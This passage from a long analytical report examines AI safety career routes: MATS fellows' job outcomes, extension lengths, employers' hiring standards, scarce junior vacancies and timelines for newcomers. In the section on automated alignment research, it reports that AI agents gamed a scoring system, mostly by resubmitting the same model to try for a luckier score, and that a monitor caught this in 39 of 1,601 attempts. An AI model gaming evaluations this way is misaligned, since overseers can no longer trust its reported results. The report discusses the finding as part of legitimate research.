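| Co-founded a safety organization | 6% | 1 |
| No employment | 17% | 3 |

These rows cover only 16 people. Later in the same retrospective, MATS says that about 17% of fellows, which would be three people, found work at "established orgs". This conflicts with the 6% at technical safety organizations unless the other two worked at established organizations of a different kind, which would bring the total to 18. One of those two may be a fellow who joined a frontier company in a technical role outside safety.

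Between one and four people therefore had a salaried safety research job. The count is one if only the person at the technical safety organization qualifies, and four if all three people at established organizations were doing safety research and the founder was drawing a salary.

MATS's headline figure for the same group is that 61%, or 11 people, were working full-time on AI safety. At most four of the 11 had salaried safety jobs, so at least seven must have been independent researchers or PhD students. Both are reasonable ways to continue after a fellowship, but readers of "working full-time on AI safety" will probably imagine more employees.

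MATS defines employment as any paid position in a company, in academia or in another program that provides an income and professional engagement. A funded PhD would count, and so might some grants. The three people without employment had nothing of this kind about four and a half months after the extension ended. (MATS rounds this to five months, and in one place says three.)

Three of the 18 fellows who responded had no paid position, but 18 responses are too few for a reliable rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 41%, and that assumes the respondents were typical of the cohort. The share of the whole cohort without a paid position could be anywhere from 8%, if all 18 fellows who didn't respond had one, to 58%, if none did. The follow-up is good evidence that some capable fellows were still without paid work after two periods of mentored research, but it can't show how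 common this was.

Fellows who wanted to do a PhD seem to have had an easier time than those who wanted a job. Two got their first choice, which was to start or continue a PhD. One person who planned to join a safety organization did so, and said this "probably only happened because of MATS". Several people tried and failed to join frontier companies, and at least one person who had hoped to join one was unemployed.

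The only later data on this cohort come from MATS's late-2025 alumni survey. Ten cohort members answered it, but the published results don't include start dates or credible figures on employers. No similar follow-up of a later extension cohort seems to be public, so the best evidence on this question is almost two years old and dates from when the program had different terms.

### Why some searches stalled

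MATS called the cases of unemployment "a partial failure of our offboarding processes", meaning the help it gives fellows as they leave. Some fellows had few backup plans when their first choice fell through. Others struggled to move from supervised research to industry jobs, or didn't yet have the technical skills or research experience that employers wanted. MATS also blamed a shortage of safety positions relative to the number of researchers who want them.

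At the time, research managers might encourage fellows to think about their careers, but MATS had no developed process for this. MATS proposed offering regular career coaching during the extension, having fellows practice job applications, and checking early for those likely to have trouble, such as fellows with visa problems or only one plan. Between 30% and 50% of the fellows in the end-of-extension survey had raised concerns about visas or location. Coaching can't get them work permits, though it can help them choose where to apply.

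MATS has since acted on some of this. Its research managers now give career advice, and *Extension Program Manager* (2026), a MATS job ad, describes two posts for managers who will run professional development sessions, manage fellows' departures from the program and track what happens to them afterwards. One of the new managers could specialize in coaching and placing fellows. If the managers record the date each fellow starts work, MATS will have most of the data it needs to publish a proper distribution of how long fellows take to find a first paid job.

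According to the same ad, which gives no numbers, fellows have typically "secured their next career step" by the end of the extension. The steps it lists include pursuing funding for independent research and continuing into further research, so a fellow who had only applied for a grant might count as a success. The outcome may therefore be less of an improvement on the 2024 result than it sounds.

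### How the longer extension delays the job search

The MATS extension lasted four months in 2024 and had grown to 6 to 12 months by the Summer 2025 call for applications. The longer extension gives fellows more time and a steadier income, but almost everyone who accepts it waits longer for a first salaried job.

The Summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and ended with a symposium on August 22, 2025, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. MATS reported that 75 were continuing into the extension. After the usual two-week break, a six-month extension would have ended in early March 2026 and a twelve-month one in early September 2026.

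If MATS had used the colleges' six-month checkpoint, it would have checked on this cohort around February 22, 2026, when all 75 should still have been on stipends. Even if the other 23 had all found salaried safety jobs, the cohort's rate would have been only 23%. At twelve months, the fellows on the longest extensions would still be two weeks from finishing. By 18 months, in February 2027, everyone will have had some time to start a job, though some will have had less than six months.

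This makes it hard to compare the Summer 2025 cohort with the Winter 2023–24 cohort. Nine months after the main program, a Summer 2025 fellow could still be on a MATS stipend. That fellow would take longer to reach a salaried job than someone in the earlier cohort, but would probably be under much less financial pressure.

The extra months are useful for research. At the end of the Winter 2023–24 main program, over 60% of fellows considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in AI safety, making it the most commonly named obstacle. Many of those who stayed for the extension felt that after ten weeks they had only just built momentum and were far from publishable results. In Summer 2026, MATS ran a large stream in which mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organizations shared applicants. MATS's *Summer 2026* says that fellows in this stream frequently receive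 funding and mentorship after MATS to finish their projects, usually ending with a paper on which they are first or joint first author. It adds that they often end up working at places like those three organizations, but doesn't say how often or how soon.

Writing a paper presumably makes the later job search easier, but nobody seems to have tested whether it saves as much time as it takes. A year's extension delays the first job for a fellow who could have found one after three months of searching, but it gives someone who would have spent that year applying without success an income, a mentor and probably a publication. MATS could investigate this tradeoff by comparing extension fellows with people who left after the main program, although the strongest fellows might be overrepresented in either group.

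The stipend can also hide a job search that is going badly. A fellow in the sixth month of an extension looks the same in MATS's records whether they have signed a contract or had ten rejections. Fellows from the 2024 extension advised their successors to plan seriously for what came next and line up concrete options. A stipend for up to a year makes this easier to put off. The new program managers will also help select fellows for "further extensions", so some may go from one funded period to another.

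### Taking a second fellowship

Some people follow one program with another, which delays a salaried job much as an extension does. In an analysis of the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni from nine fellowships, 72 (11.1%) had done another fellowship afterwards, and 80 (12.4%) had done one before.

| Fellowship | People in the dataset | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship afterwards |
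|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 0% |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |

The rows add up to 665, presumably because some people attended more than one of the nine programs. Leaving out the four that focus on policy and journalism (GovAI, Talos, Tarbell and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) hardly changes the result. In the other five, 54 of 452 people, or 12%, went on to another fellowship.

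The gap between MATS and ERA is too large to be due to chance alone. The analyst suggested that ERA might be an earlier step before other fellowships, and a commenter who had applied to several programs also saw MATS as more senior. But the comparison favors MATS, because most of its fellows can stay for an extension. A MATS fellow who does another six months of mentored research is counted as doing one fellowship, while an ERA fellow who does the same at a different program is counted as doing two. The 6.9% is therefore weak evidence that MATS fellows get jobs sooner.

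The true rates are probably somewhat higher than those in the table, because people still in their first fellowship had not had a chance to start another, and some alumni may not have listed every program on LinkedIn. The analyst also worked quickly, using AI tools to extract information and judging by eye who worked in AI safety. That judgment affects the estimate that 80% stayed in the field much more than it affects these rates, which depend on whether a fellowship is listed on someone's profile.

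The analyst thought it inefficient for so many people to need a second program when all nine programs were meant to lead directly to a job. One commenter disagreed, arguing that a fellowship is transition funding combined with mentorship, and that some people will need about three months of it, others about six, and some will change careers later or not at all. This seems right about the training, since six months is short compared with a PhD. A second program may also be better for someone whose first project failed or who wants to change research areas.

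However, there is usually a gap between the two programs. For example, a fellow might start a three-month program in early June 2026, finish in early September, and apply to MATS just before the September 6 deadline. If accepted, she would start MATS on January 19, 2027 and finish on April 10. She would then have had about six months of training in ten months, with no stipend for the four and a half months in between, and she might not have started looking for a salaried job.

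## Has the bar for junior hires risen since 2023?

Competition for junior research jobs has probably increased since 2023, and employers seem to want people who need less help. It is much harder to tell whether there are fewer junior jobs. People who say the bar has risen may mean any of these three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| More people apply for each job | Applicants per vacancy at the same employers in 2023 and today |
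| Employers require more of the people they hire | Stricter requirements for the same role, or a higher pass mark on the same test |
| Fewer jobs are open to juniors | Yearly counts of vacancies or hires for people with less than about two years' experience |

Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose an employer has two vacancies each year and gets 50 applicants one year and 200 the next. The second year's hires will probably be stronger, even if the employer would have been happy with people like the first year's. An employer with a higher minimum standard may leave a job empty however many people apply. The number of junior jobs can also grow while each applicant's chances fall.

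### More applicants for each job

Around January 2026, Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that applications to MATS were growing by 40% to 70% a year. The field was growing by about 25% a year, according to an estimate he had seen on LessWrong. If job applications grew as fast as applications to MATS, and vacancies grew as fast as the field, applicants per vacancy would rise by 12% to 36% a year, or 40% to 150% over three years.

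This is a rough guess, because applications to MATS are an imperfect stand-in for job applications. Many applicants never get far enough to compete for a research job, and one person can apply to several cohorts. Advertising can also attract people with little chance. But Kidd said MATS had only just started to advertise, so most of the earlier growth probably came from real interest. Applications to BlueDot's courses were growing much faster, at about 370% a year, a rate he thought could not last.

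The number of advertised jobs has grown less steadily. AI-related postings on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, rose throughout 2023, leveled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025, according to its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025). The board covers far more than junior research jobs, but if interest in the field kept growing through 2024 while postings did not, competition must have increased that year.

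### What employers told MATS in 2024 and 2025

MATS has twice interviewed employers about the people they need. It held 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024 for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, with senior researchers, organization leaders, funders and policy experts. John Teichman held another 23 for MATS in the last quarter of 2025, mainly with team leads, program leads, founders and hiring managers. Both reports summarize what interviewees said, and neither counts hires.

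MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use the results to choose the next ones, usually within an existing research agenda. Connectors link theory to experiments and start new lines of research. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful as managers and communicators who help others do more.

| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
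|---|---|---|
| Iterator | First choice of AI companies' safety teams and small organizations | Still the strongest demand, but employers expected AI to take over much of the work |
| Connector | Little demand, except for people with a strong record | Most technical organizations interviewed expected their value to rise within two years |
| Amplifier | First choice of organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing |

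In 2024, small organizations wanted Iterators with some experience, though not necessarily a lot, and MATS thought even inexperienced ones could contribute a good deal to teams with many experiments to run. One of the report's authors wrote in the comments that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, with 10 Amplifiers to manage them and only one or two Connectors. AI companies already preferred experienced Iterators, and nearly all their roles required very good software development skills because newcomers had to find their way around a huge codebase.

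Employers still wanted Iterators in late 2025, but Teichman described organizations that could take only people who needed minimal supervision, typically experienced researchers who could set their own agenda. He wrote in a comment that AI companies were looking for a cross between a Connector and an Iterator, or at least Iterators with "extreme research taste". Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions, keep a project to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance.

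The change between the two reports is the best available evidence that employers' standards have risen, at least for independence and judgment. The evidence isn't strong, because the interviewers, interviewees and some of the questions differed, and the later interviews also covered governance jobs. If the later interviews happened to include more impatient employers, that could produce the same change even if nobody had changed their hiring criteria. MATS also has an interest in the result, since employers who rely on trusted references and long observation have a greater need for programs like MATS.

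Employers' forecasts are even less reliable. The 2024 interviewees disagreed about future needs, and when a commenter asked how well that report had held up, Teichman replied that MATS had not specifically checked. Kidd expects Amplifiers to become the most sought-after type within a year or two, whereas many of Teichman's interviewees emphasized Connectors. Either shift would be bad for most newcomers, because Connectors usually need a long time before they produce useful work and Amplifiers learn mostly on the job.

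A commenter on the 2024 report pointed out another problem with asking existing organizations, comparing it to asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A small organization often exists to pursue its founder's ideas, so it has little use for someone with a different agenda. That person might still help the field by founding a new organization, but a hiring manager wouldn't mention that.

### Why employers with money still reject juniors

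Kidd says hiring managers tell him that they have the money and a clear need, but that candidates aren't good enough. Teichman points to a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise. Each can mentor only a few juniors before mentoring quality falls, so an organization can run out of supervision long before it runs out of money, and it then looks for people who need very little supervision.

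This effect can be strong. Suppose a nonprofit has two senior researchers who can each spend 10 hours a week supervising. Its three junior researchers need five hours each, which leaves five hours. It has money for five more people, and could use those hours on one more junior or on five experienced researchers who need an hour each. If it can find and hire only two experienced researchers, the remaining three hours aren't enough for a junior, so three funded jobs stay empty even if hundreds of juniors apply.

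Limited supervision also makes hiring mistakes more damaging. If the nonprofit hires someone who seemed independent but turns out to need five hours of supervision a week, that person takes up all its spare supervision time. Employers therefore want to know how a candidate works, and they give more weight to a reference from a respected colleague who has worked with the candidate than to a degree, an interview or even a publication. Professors' references help much less, because employers expect professors to praise all their students highly.

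Newcomers now need more evidence of their ability, whether or not the jobs require more ability than before. If two candidates can work equally independently, the one who has spent months with a well-known mentor has better evidence of it. This helps explain why a program can improve someone's job prospects even if it teaches them little.

Even completing a full program may not convince employers. Some told Teichman that three-month projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them see four to five times as many candidates but produce less research. Employers also wanted a standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. MATS's existing ratings suggest that mentors may find it hard to judge these qualities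 separately.

The shortage of supervisors dates back to at least 2024. In a study that year, MATS investigated the common claim that a lack of research leadership was the field's main constraint, and found it only partly true, mostly at mid-sized organizations. But a member of Anthropic's interpretability team said the team saw managers as its most important hires and that a lack of them would probably limit its growth. By late 2025, Teichman called the shortage of supervisors a major bottleneck for technical organizations in general.

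Rapid growth has probably made it even harder for junior candidates to get hired. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, which means two new members for every existing one. He believed that one person on that team had 18 direct reports, and that managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20. The 2024 reply to the Anthropic commenter had assumed that one manager makes room for 5 to 10 Iterators. Teams with so few managers want hires who can soon lead others, which few recent program graduates can do.

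By the same arithmetic, the pressure on juniors could ease. If the invented nonprofit hired or promoted one more person with 10 hours a week for supervision, it could take two more juniors and still have five hours to spare. According to the 2024 report, many organizations promote managers from among their own junior staff, often after a year or more. Juniors could therefore make room for later hires by becoming managers, but only if employers hire them now.

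Organizations also reject some applicants for reasons other than a lack of supervisors. Teichman found that some large organizations had enough senior people but couldn't get approval for more staff. At AI companies, some safety employees turn research into product changes. They must make a model safer without making it worse at coding or following instructions, which takes senior engineering skills and experience with the company's systems. Companies fill many of these jobs from their own engineering staff, so a fellow with a good paper has little chance of getting one.

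### Whether AI tools raise the bar

According to Teichman's interviews, senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than junior ones do. Seniors notice and correct badly designed generated code, while juniors often accept it and build something that has to be rewritten. If this is right, AI makes good judgment more valuable and coding ability less so. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work.

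Kidd thinks the tools will also lower the minimum technical skill needed to contribute. He sees an advantage for young people, who may have used the latest tools constantly while older engineers were in jobs that didn't require them. Some companies have started to allow AI in coding interviews. MATS's coding test still checked for AI use when Kidd spoke, so someone applying to both MATS and one of those companies had to code well both with and without AI.

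These impressions are informed, but they don't measure how juniors and seniors perform with the same tools. Experiments published in 2026 give better evidence on the related question of how much of an Iterator's work AI agents can do by themselves. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces safety failures in language models with very little human help. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) introduced agents that work on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. Anthropic reported that the agents did better than human researchers.

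The most detailed experiment is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The researchers gave AI agents ten known problems to fix, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent looked up earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then repeated the process, using what it and the others had learned.

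The score measured how far a method had moved the model from its original performance toward a perfect result. It combined three to five benchmarks, and a method had to improve on every one to score above zero. The evaluation also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods improved results on all ten problems, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and also worked on larger models.

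For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour each, five agents would cost about $130 over that time, excluding training hardware. One researcher cost up to $1,200 for eight hours.

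Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair to the humans, who submitted ideas without being able to test and improve them. On three of the seven problems, no human proposal that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. The agents could detect such failures and try something else. They also got credit for the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which benefited from luck.

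In the published results for deception, the agents' lead over human researchers depends heavily on whether averages or best methods are compared. Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. A skilled person with a week to run experiments might well have matched that method.

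Even so, most of what the agents did is what MATS expects of an Iterator. They read the literature, tried a method, looked at the result and planned the next experiment. In a separate test closer to a company's own work, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model, though only on the ten problems in the study. Employers who predicted less demand for junior execution work were probably right about the tasks, but their prediction about jobs is more speculative, because cheaper experiments could also lead teams to run many more and hire people to manage the results.

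The experiment doesn't show that experienced researchers are safer from automation than juniors, because it included no junior group and the ideas that lost came from experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets performed about equally well, so expert guidance about which method to try had no measurable benefit on this kind of problem, even though choosing research directions is the skill that is supposed to protect senior staff.

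Humans still chose the problems and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to research whose success is hard to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many such tasks, and that AI agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor humans notice. If so, employers will need more people who can find subtle mistakes, and most juniors have had little chance to learn how.

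Agents may also compete with juniors for senior researchers' time. In the August study, an AI monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score. A team that relied on such results would presumably still want a person to check the important ones. A senior researcher with five spare hours a week could spend them supervising a new colleague or checking the output of dozens of agents. The colleague might be able to supervise others in a year or two, which is a good reason to choose her, but a team in a hurry may choose the agents.

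Newcomers are also building these systems. Chen and Zhang both did their work in Anthropic's fellowship. Designing a fair test for AI researchers and working out how they might cheat is research that a capable newcomer can do, at least with an experienced supervisor.

### How many jobs are open to juniors

*The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations on June 17, 2026. Only 6% of them, about four jobs, were clearly open to people early in their careers. Another 46%, about 32 jobs, had explicitly senior titles such as director or principal. The count comes directly from the organizations' hiring systems and has no named author.

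The 6% includes only roles whose title contained a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or whose description asked for no more than two years' experience. It would exclude an ad for a "research engineer" that didn't mention years of experience, even if the employer would hire a recent graduate. If every role without a senior title were open to juniors, the share would be 54%. The true share lies between the two, and is probably much closer to 6% if Teichman is right about what employers want.

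The count also includes non-research jobs, so some of the senior roles are in management or operations. Internships and fellowships count as accessible, although neither is a paid research position in the sense used here, so fewer than four salaried research jobs may have explicitly welcomed juniors.

Only 11 of the 69 ads gave a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. This is close to the "3-5 years" of engineering experience that worried MATS fellows in 2024, so the two figures don't suggest a rise. Both are very weak evidence, since one comes from 11 ads for different kinds of work and the other from a remark about top companies. The ads were also counted on a single day, so a low share of junior vacancies would suggest that such jobs have become scarcer only if the share had been higher in 2023.

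Job ads also miss some hiring. AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that its figures may understate how hard it is to enter the field, because organizations often fill senior jobs through their networks without advertising them. But some juniors also get jobs this way, for example when Anthropic or a mentor's organization hires a fellow. These openings go mainly to people already in a program.

Some evidence from employers is more encouraging. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* concluded that people don't need ten years' experience or a niche skill set to contribute, and that initiative and a willingness to learn are often enough. The bar for juniors could still be high, since an employer can reject everyone with less than four years' experience without asking for ten. 80,000 Hours also tries to draw people into the field, so it has a reason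 to emphasize the good news.

Formal qualifications don't seem to have become more important for getting into programs. Kidd said that about 15% of MATS fellows had a PhD, compared with 20% of the alumni in MATS's 2024 survey, and that 20% of fellows had no bachelor's degree yet. The median age was 27. But he also said that fellows with previous research experience do much better on average, and he advised many people to stay in academia. Newcomers may not need a doctorate, but those without one need another way to get research experience.

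The number of junior jobs may be growing even if most vacancies are for senior people. Besides Anthropic's alignment science team, Kidd cited FAR AI, a nonprofit that was doubling in size each year. If junior roles fell from 10% to 6% of all vacancies while the number of vacancies doubled, there would still be 20% more junior jobs. Larger fellowships could also lead to more junior jobs if companies keep hiring a similar share of their fellows.

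New organizations could create more openings. Kidd counted about a dozen venture capital firms focused on AI safety, along with several incubators and large amounts of grant money, but he thought there were too few founders. A new organization may also be a hard place for a junior to start, because the only supervisor may be the founder, who also has to raise money and run the organization.

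## How long does the whole route take, counting preparation?

The idea that a newcomer can get an alignment job within one to two years grew out of career advice written since 2018, and doesn't seem to come from any single study. Most of that advice relied on individual cases and gave a timeline for one stage or one kind of person.

### Where the expectation comes from

The shortest figure is about six weeks, the time Daniel Ziegler spent preparing for the interview that got him a job at OpenAI, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Before applying, he had dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford, which might have taken six years, and considered what to do next. He thought many other people could do the same, but he already had the background that got him into Stanford's program, and the job was in engineering. The other guest, Catherine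 Olsson, had left a PhD in computational neuroscience to become a research engineer at Google Brain.

The episode inspired *How to become an AI safety researcher*, a set of interviews with eleven researchers about how they entered the field. The interviewer warned that the eleven were not a random sample and that survivorship bias could matter. Someone who studied for two years and then gave up would not have been interviewed.

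In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, Rogers-Smith (2022) wrote that strong software engineers could apply for some jobs immediately or retrain in machine learning. Undergraduates who wanted a PhD needed publications, so he advised them to do research in the summers of their second and third years, and some would need a further year or more as a research assistant. He drew on advice and feedback from about 15 people, and on what employers said they wanted. DeepMind, for example, was probably interested in interviewing anyone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. That shows what it took to get an interview at the time, but not how many people with this ability got a job.

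80,000 Hours gave a wider range in its career review *AI safety technical research*, which Hilton (2023) read aloud for a podcast in December 2023, in *Career review*. It had seen "exceptionally talented people" move from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year, but other people might need several years to build up their skills. The review doesn't give the number of moves 80,000 Hours had seen or the typical time they took.

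*How to be an AI safety research engineer* gives the estimate closest to one to two years. It says learning the skills and finding a job should take "about a year", depending on the reader's background. This seems to be based on the author's own experience. The author also puts the chance of getting a job after a BlueDot course at around 30% and thinks most fellowships are similar, but gives no source for either claim. If 30% is about right, most people can't expect to learn the skills and find a job within a year.

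80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which summarizes answers from 38 leaders of AI safety organizations, may also have contributed to the expectation. Several leaders said that people with one to three years' experience in a relevant skill could need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to be hired, but they excluded technical research jobs. Candidates also gain those one to three years of experience before the course and the job search.

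An estimate of one to two years may not apply to everybody. The shorter figures come mostly from strong engineers and doctoral students, many of whom wanted engineering jobs, which have never required a PhD. 80,000 Hours says in the same career review that the vast majority of research leads, who choose and run projects, have a PhD.

### What comes before admission

A newcomer first has to learn Python, some linear algebra, calculus and probability, and the basics of deep learning. People who already have a quantitative degree can learn this quickly. *AGI safety career advice* tells physicists and mathematicians that first-year undergraduate math is enough to start deep learning research, and that coding is a much more important prerequisite.

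Newcomers usually replicate published papers next, because they know what a correct result looks like. Rogers-Smith treats a couple of hundred hours as a serious effort, and suggests showing the plan to a potential employer first. Two hundred hours is five weeks of full-time work, or 20 weeks at ten hours a week. For people interested in theory, he suggests spending about 50 hours reading on one topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it, though this only tests whether they like the work.

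Admission to a selective program then requires a finished project. A strong reference from someone important is also key, Kidd told Cognitive Revolution. MATS sends its own questions to the referees of applicants who get far enough in the process. A newcomer who knows no researchers has to work with one before applying to get such a reference, which is one reason to do an earlier program. A SPAR project takes three months and ARENA's course takes five weeks, so doing both would take about four months, plus the wait for each to start.

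Many MATS fellows have done another program first. In the LinkedIn analysis of nine fellowships, 15% of MATS alumni had done another of the nine before MATS. The nine didn't include SPAR or ARENA, so the share who had done any earlier program is probably higher.

Fellows also tend to have spent several years studying or working. Their median age is 27, which leaves five years to build experience for someone who graduated at 22. Kidd thought the oldest fellow in one recent cohort was between 55 and 60. Age is a rough guide to experience, and much of that time may have had nothing to do with AI. Still, a fellow who says the move took a year may be leaving out relevant experience, such as three years as a software engineer.

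### Applying more than once

About a quarter of the applicants for MATS's Summer 2026 cohort had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* compares them with everyone else. At stage 3, the last stage, mentors ranked the applicants they wanted.

| | Returning | First-time |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 567 | 1,633 |
| Reached stage 3 on the Empirical track | 278 (49%) | 513 (31%) |
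| Share of those whom mentors ranked | 25.9% | 14.6% |
| Share of all applicants whom mentors ranked, on any track | 15.2% | 6.2% |

On the MATS Empirical track, returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely as first-timers to reach stage 3 and, once there, about 1.8 times as likely to get a ranking. MATS attributes most of their advantage to the early stages and concludes that mentors don't see the two groups very differently, but these counts don't support that. Among applicants who reached stage 3, the two groups had almost the same average scores from the earlier screening (2.51 for returning applicants and 2.44 for first-timers), so better scores don't explain the mentors' preference. Returning applicants may have known more about AI safety, chosen their mentors more carefully or done relevant research since their last attempt.

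The comparison doesn't show how much a second attempt helps any one person. Applicants who came close are probably more likely to try again, and those who have made no progress may not reapply. Applicants also reported only whether they had applied before, so MATS can't tell a second attempt from a fourth.

Even so, 86 of the 188 people in this analysis whom mentors ranked (46%) had applied before. An unsuccessful application is therefore a common part of the route into MATS, and an estimate that starts with the successful application leaves out the earlier attempt. Mentors ranked only 15% of returning applicants. If two-thirds of those got offers, as in the cohort as a whole, about 10% of returning applicants received one.

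Some streams ask for a research project as part of the application. Kidd says the project for Neel Nanda's interpretability stream takes about ten hours. A rejected applicant can publish the result and use it in the next application.

### From application to a first job

The Autumn 2026 cohort shows how long the later stages take. MATS closed applications on June 7, and the program runs for ten weeks from September 28. Later dates assume the extension starts exactly two weeks after the main program, and the last two rows add a five-month job search.

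| Event | Date | Months since the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | June 7, 2026 | 0 |
| Main program starts | September 28, 2026 | 4 |
| Main program ends | December 4, 2026 | 6 |
| Six-month extension ends | Mid-June 2027 | 12 |
| Twelve-month extension ends | Mid-December 2027 | 18 |
| Job starts after six-month extension and search | Mid-November 2027 | 17 |
| Job starts after twelve-month extension and search | Mid-May 2028 | 23 |

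The five months are an assumption, though some of MATS's 2024 extension fellows still had no paid work after about that long. Fellows who have signed a contract by the end of the extension won't need the extra months, while others will need more than five.

The route is shortest for fellows who go straight from the main program to a job. A fellow who started work on January 4, 2027, would do so seven months after the application deadline. But about three-quarters of MATS fellows continue into the extension, so few can be this quick.

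Preparation lengthens all of these estimates. Someone who began a year of preparation in June 2025 would take 29 to 35 months in total, with an extension and a five-month search. Even the fellow with a job in January 2027 would have taken 19 months.

Rejections also add time, but less than they used to, because MATS now runs three cohorts a year. The last three application deadlines were January 18, June 7 and September 6, 2026, which are 20 and 13 weeks apart. Someone who applied for all three cohorts and got in only on the third attempt would be in the program from January 19 to April 10, 2027. A six-month extension would end in late October 2027, and a twelve-month one in late April 2028. If she then searched for five months, she would start a job 26 to 32 months after her first application. A year of preparation before applying would bring the total to more than three years.

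### Three starting points

The next table applies the Autumn 2026 dates to three invented people, one of whom has two options. All three get into that cohort, although most real applicants did not. The preparation times and the lengths of the extension and job searches are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for each background.

| Starting point | Preparation before June 7, 2026 | After the main program | Job starts | Total |
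|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced software engineer | 6 months, alongside a job | Six-month extension, with a job lined up by the end | June 2027 | About 18 months |
| Machine learning PhD student who leaves the degree | 2 months of reading on AI safety | A job straight away | January 2027 | About 9 months |
| The same student, who goes back to finish it | 2 months of reading on AI safety | Two more years of the PhD | January 2029 | About 33 months |
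| Recent graduate with no research experience | 12 months, including one rejection | Twelve-month extension and five-month search | May 2028 | About 35 months |

The engineer can study in the evenings. Ten hours a week for six months is about 260 hours, enough for a serious attempt at replicating a paper or two. She could also apply for jobs directly, without doing MATS first, which 80,000 Hours recommends to strong software engineers. If an employer hired her after a three-month process, she would be at work before the Autumn cohort began. She could apply to MATS in the meantime, so she would lose little if no employer hired her.

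The PhD student has the least to learn, since he already has research experience and probably a publication and a professor's reference. His total time depends almost entirely on whether he finishes the degree. If he does, he may do alignment research for the whole two years without having a job in it, so the 33 months are a poor measure of how employable he was.

The graduate needs a year to learn the basics, finish a project and find a referee. In this example, she applied for the Summer 2026 cohort in January, about seven months into her preparation, and was rejected. The rejection adds nothing to her total because she was still preparing. If MATS had also turned her down in June and accepted her in September, her job would have started about four months later, in September 2028.

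Preparation explains only about a third of the 17-month gap between the engineer and the graduate. The rest comes from the longer extension and the job search. The graduate would have a job after about 24 months by following the engineer's path after the main program, while the engineer would need about 29 months on the graduate's path. A newcomer estimating her timeline should therefore consider what happens after the program as carefully as how much she has to learn first.

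### Visas and savings

Foreign fellows have less room for delay. MATS provides J-1 visas for Berkeley but no visa support for London, so London is an option only for those who can already stay in the United Kingdom. For Winter 2027, MATS plans to make offers about ten weeks after the application deadline. If the Autumn 2026 process took equally long, successful applicants had about six weeks to get a visa before the program began. A fellow who missed the start and had to wait for the next cohort would lose about 16 weeks.

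MATS sometimes lets people arrive late or take part remotely, and fellows can do the extension remotely from anywhere. Exceptionally strong candidates with other commitments can ask to work 20 hours a week instead of 40, but those who need a US J-1 visa can do this only remotely or from the United Kingdom. These options can help people keep a place in the program, but they don't give anyone the right to work afterwards. A graduate who needs a work visa has to find an employer willing to sponsor one, then wait for a decision before starting.

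Lack of savings mostly slows preparation, because preparation is unpaid by default. Three hundred hours of study takes less than two months for someone who can afford to study full-time, and seven months for someone with ten hours a week after work. Coefficient Giving offers career transition grants, though *How to be an AI safety research engineer* says they often suit mid-career people best. It also suggests that students could live on their loans while working through ARENA's material. 80,000 Hours recommends getting a job in software or machine learning engineering, which pays a salary but could easily take longer than the two years the newcomer had in mind.

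Money can also run out after the program. An Autumn 2026 fellow receives $5,000 a month, about $11,500 over the ten weeks, and MATS covers housing and meals. If she saved the whole stipend and then spent $3,000 a month, the money would last less than four months. Without an extension, other savings or help from her family, she might have to take a job outside AI safety before finishing a five-month search.
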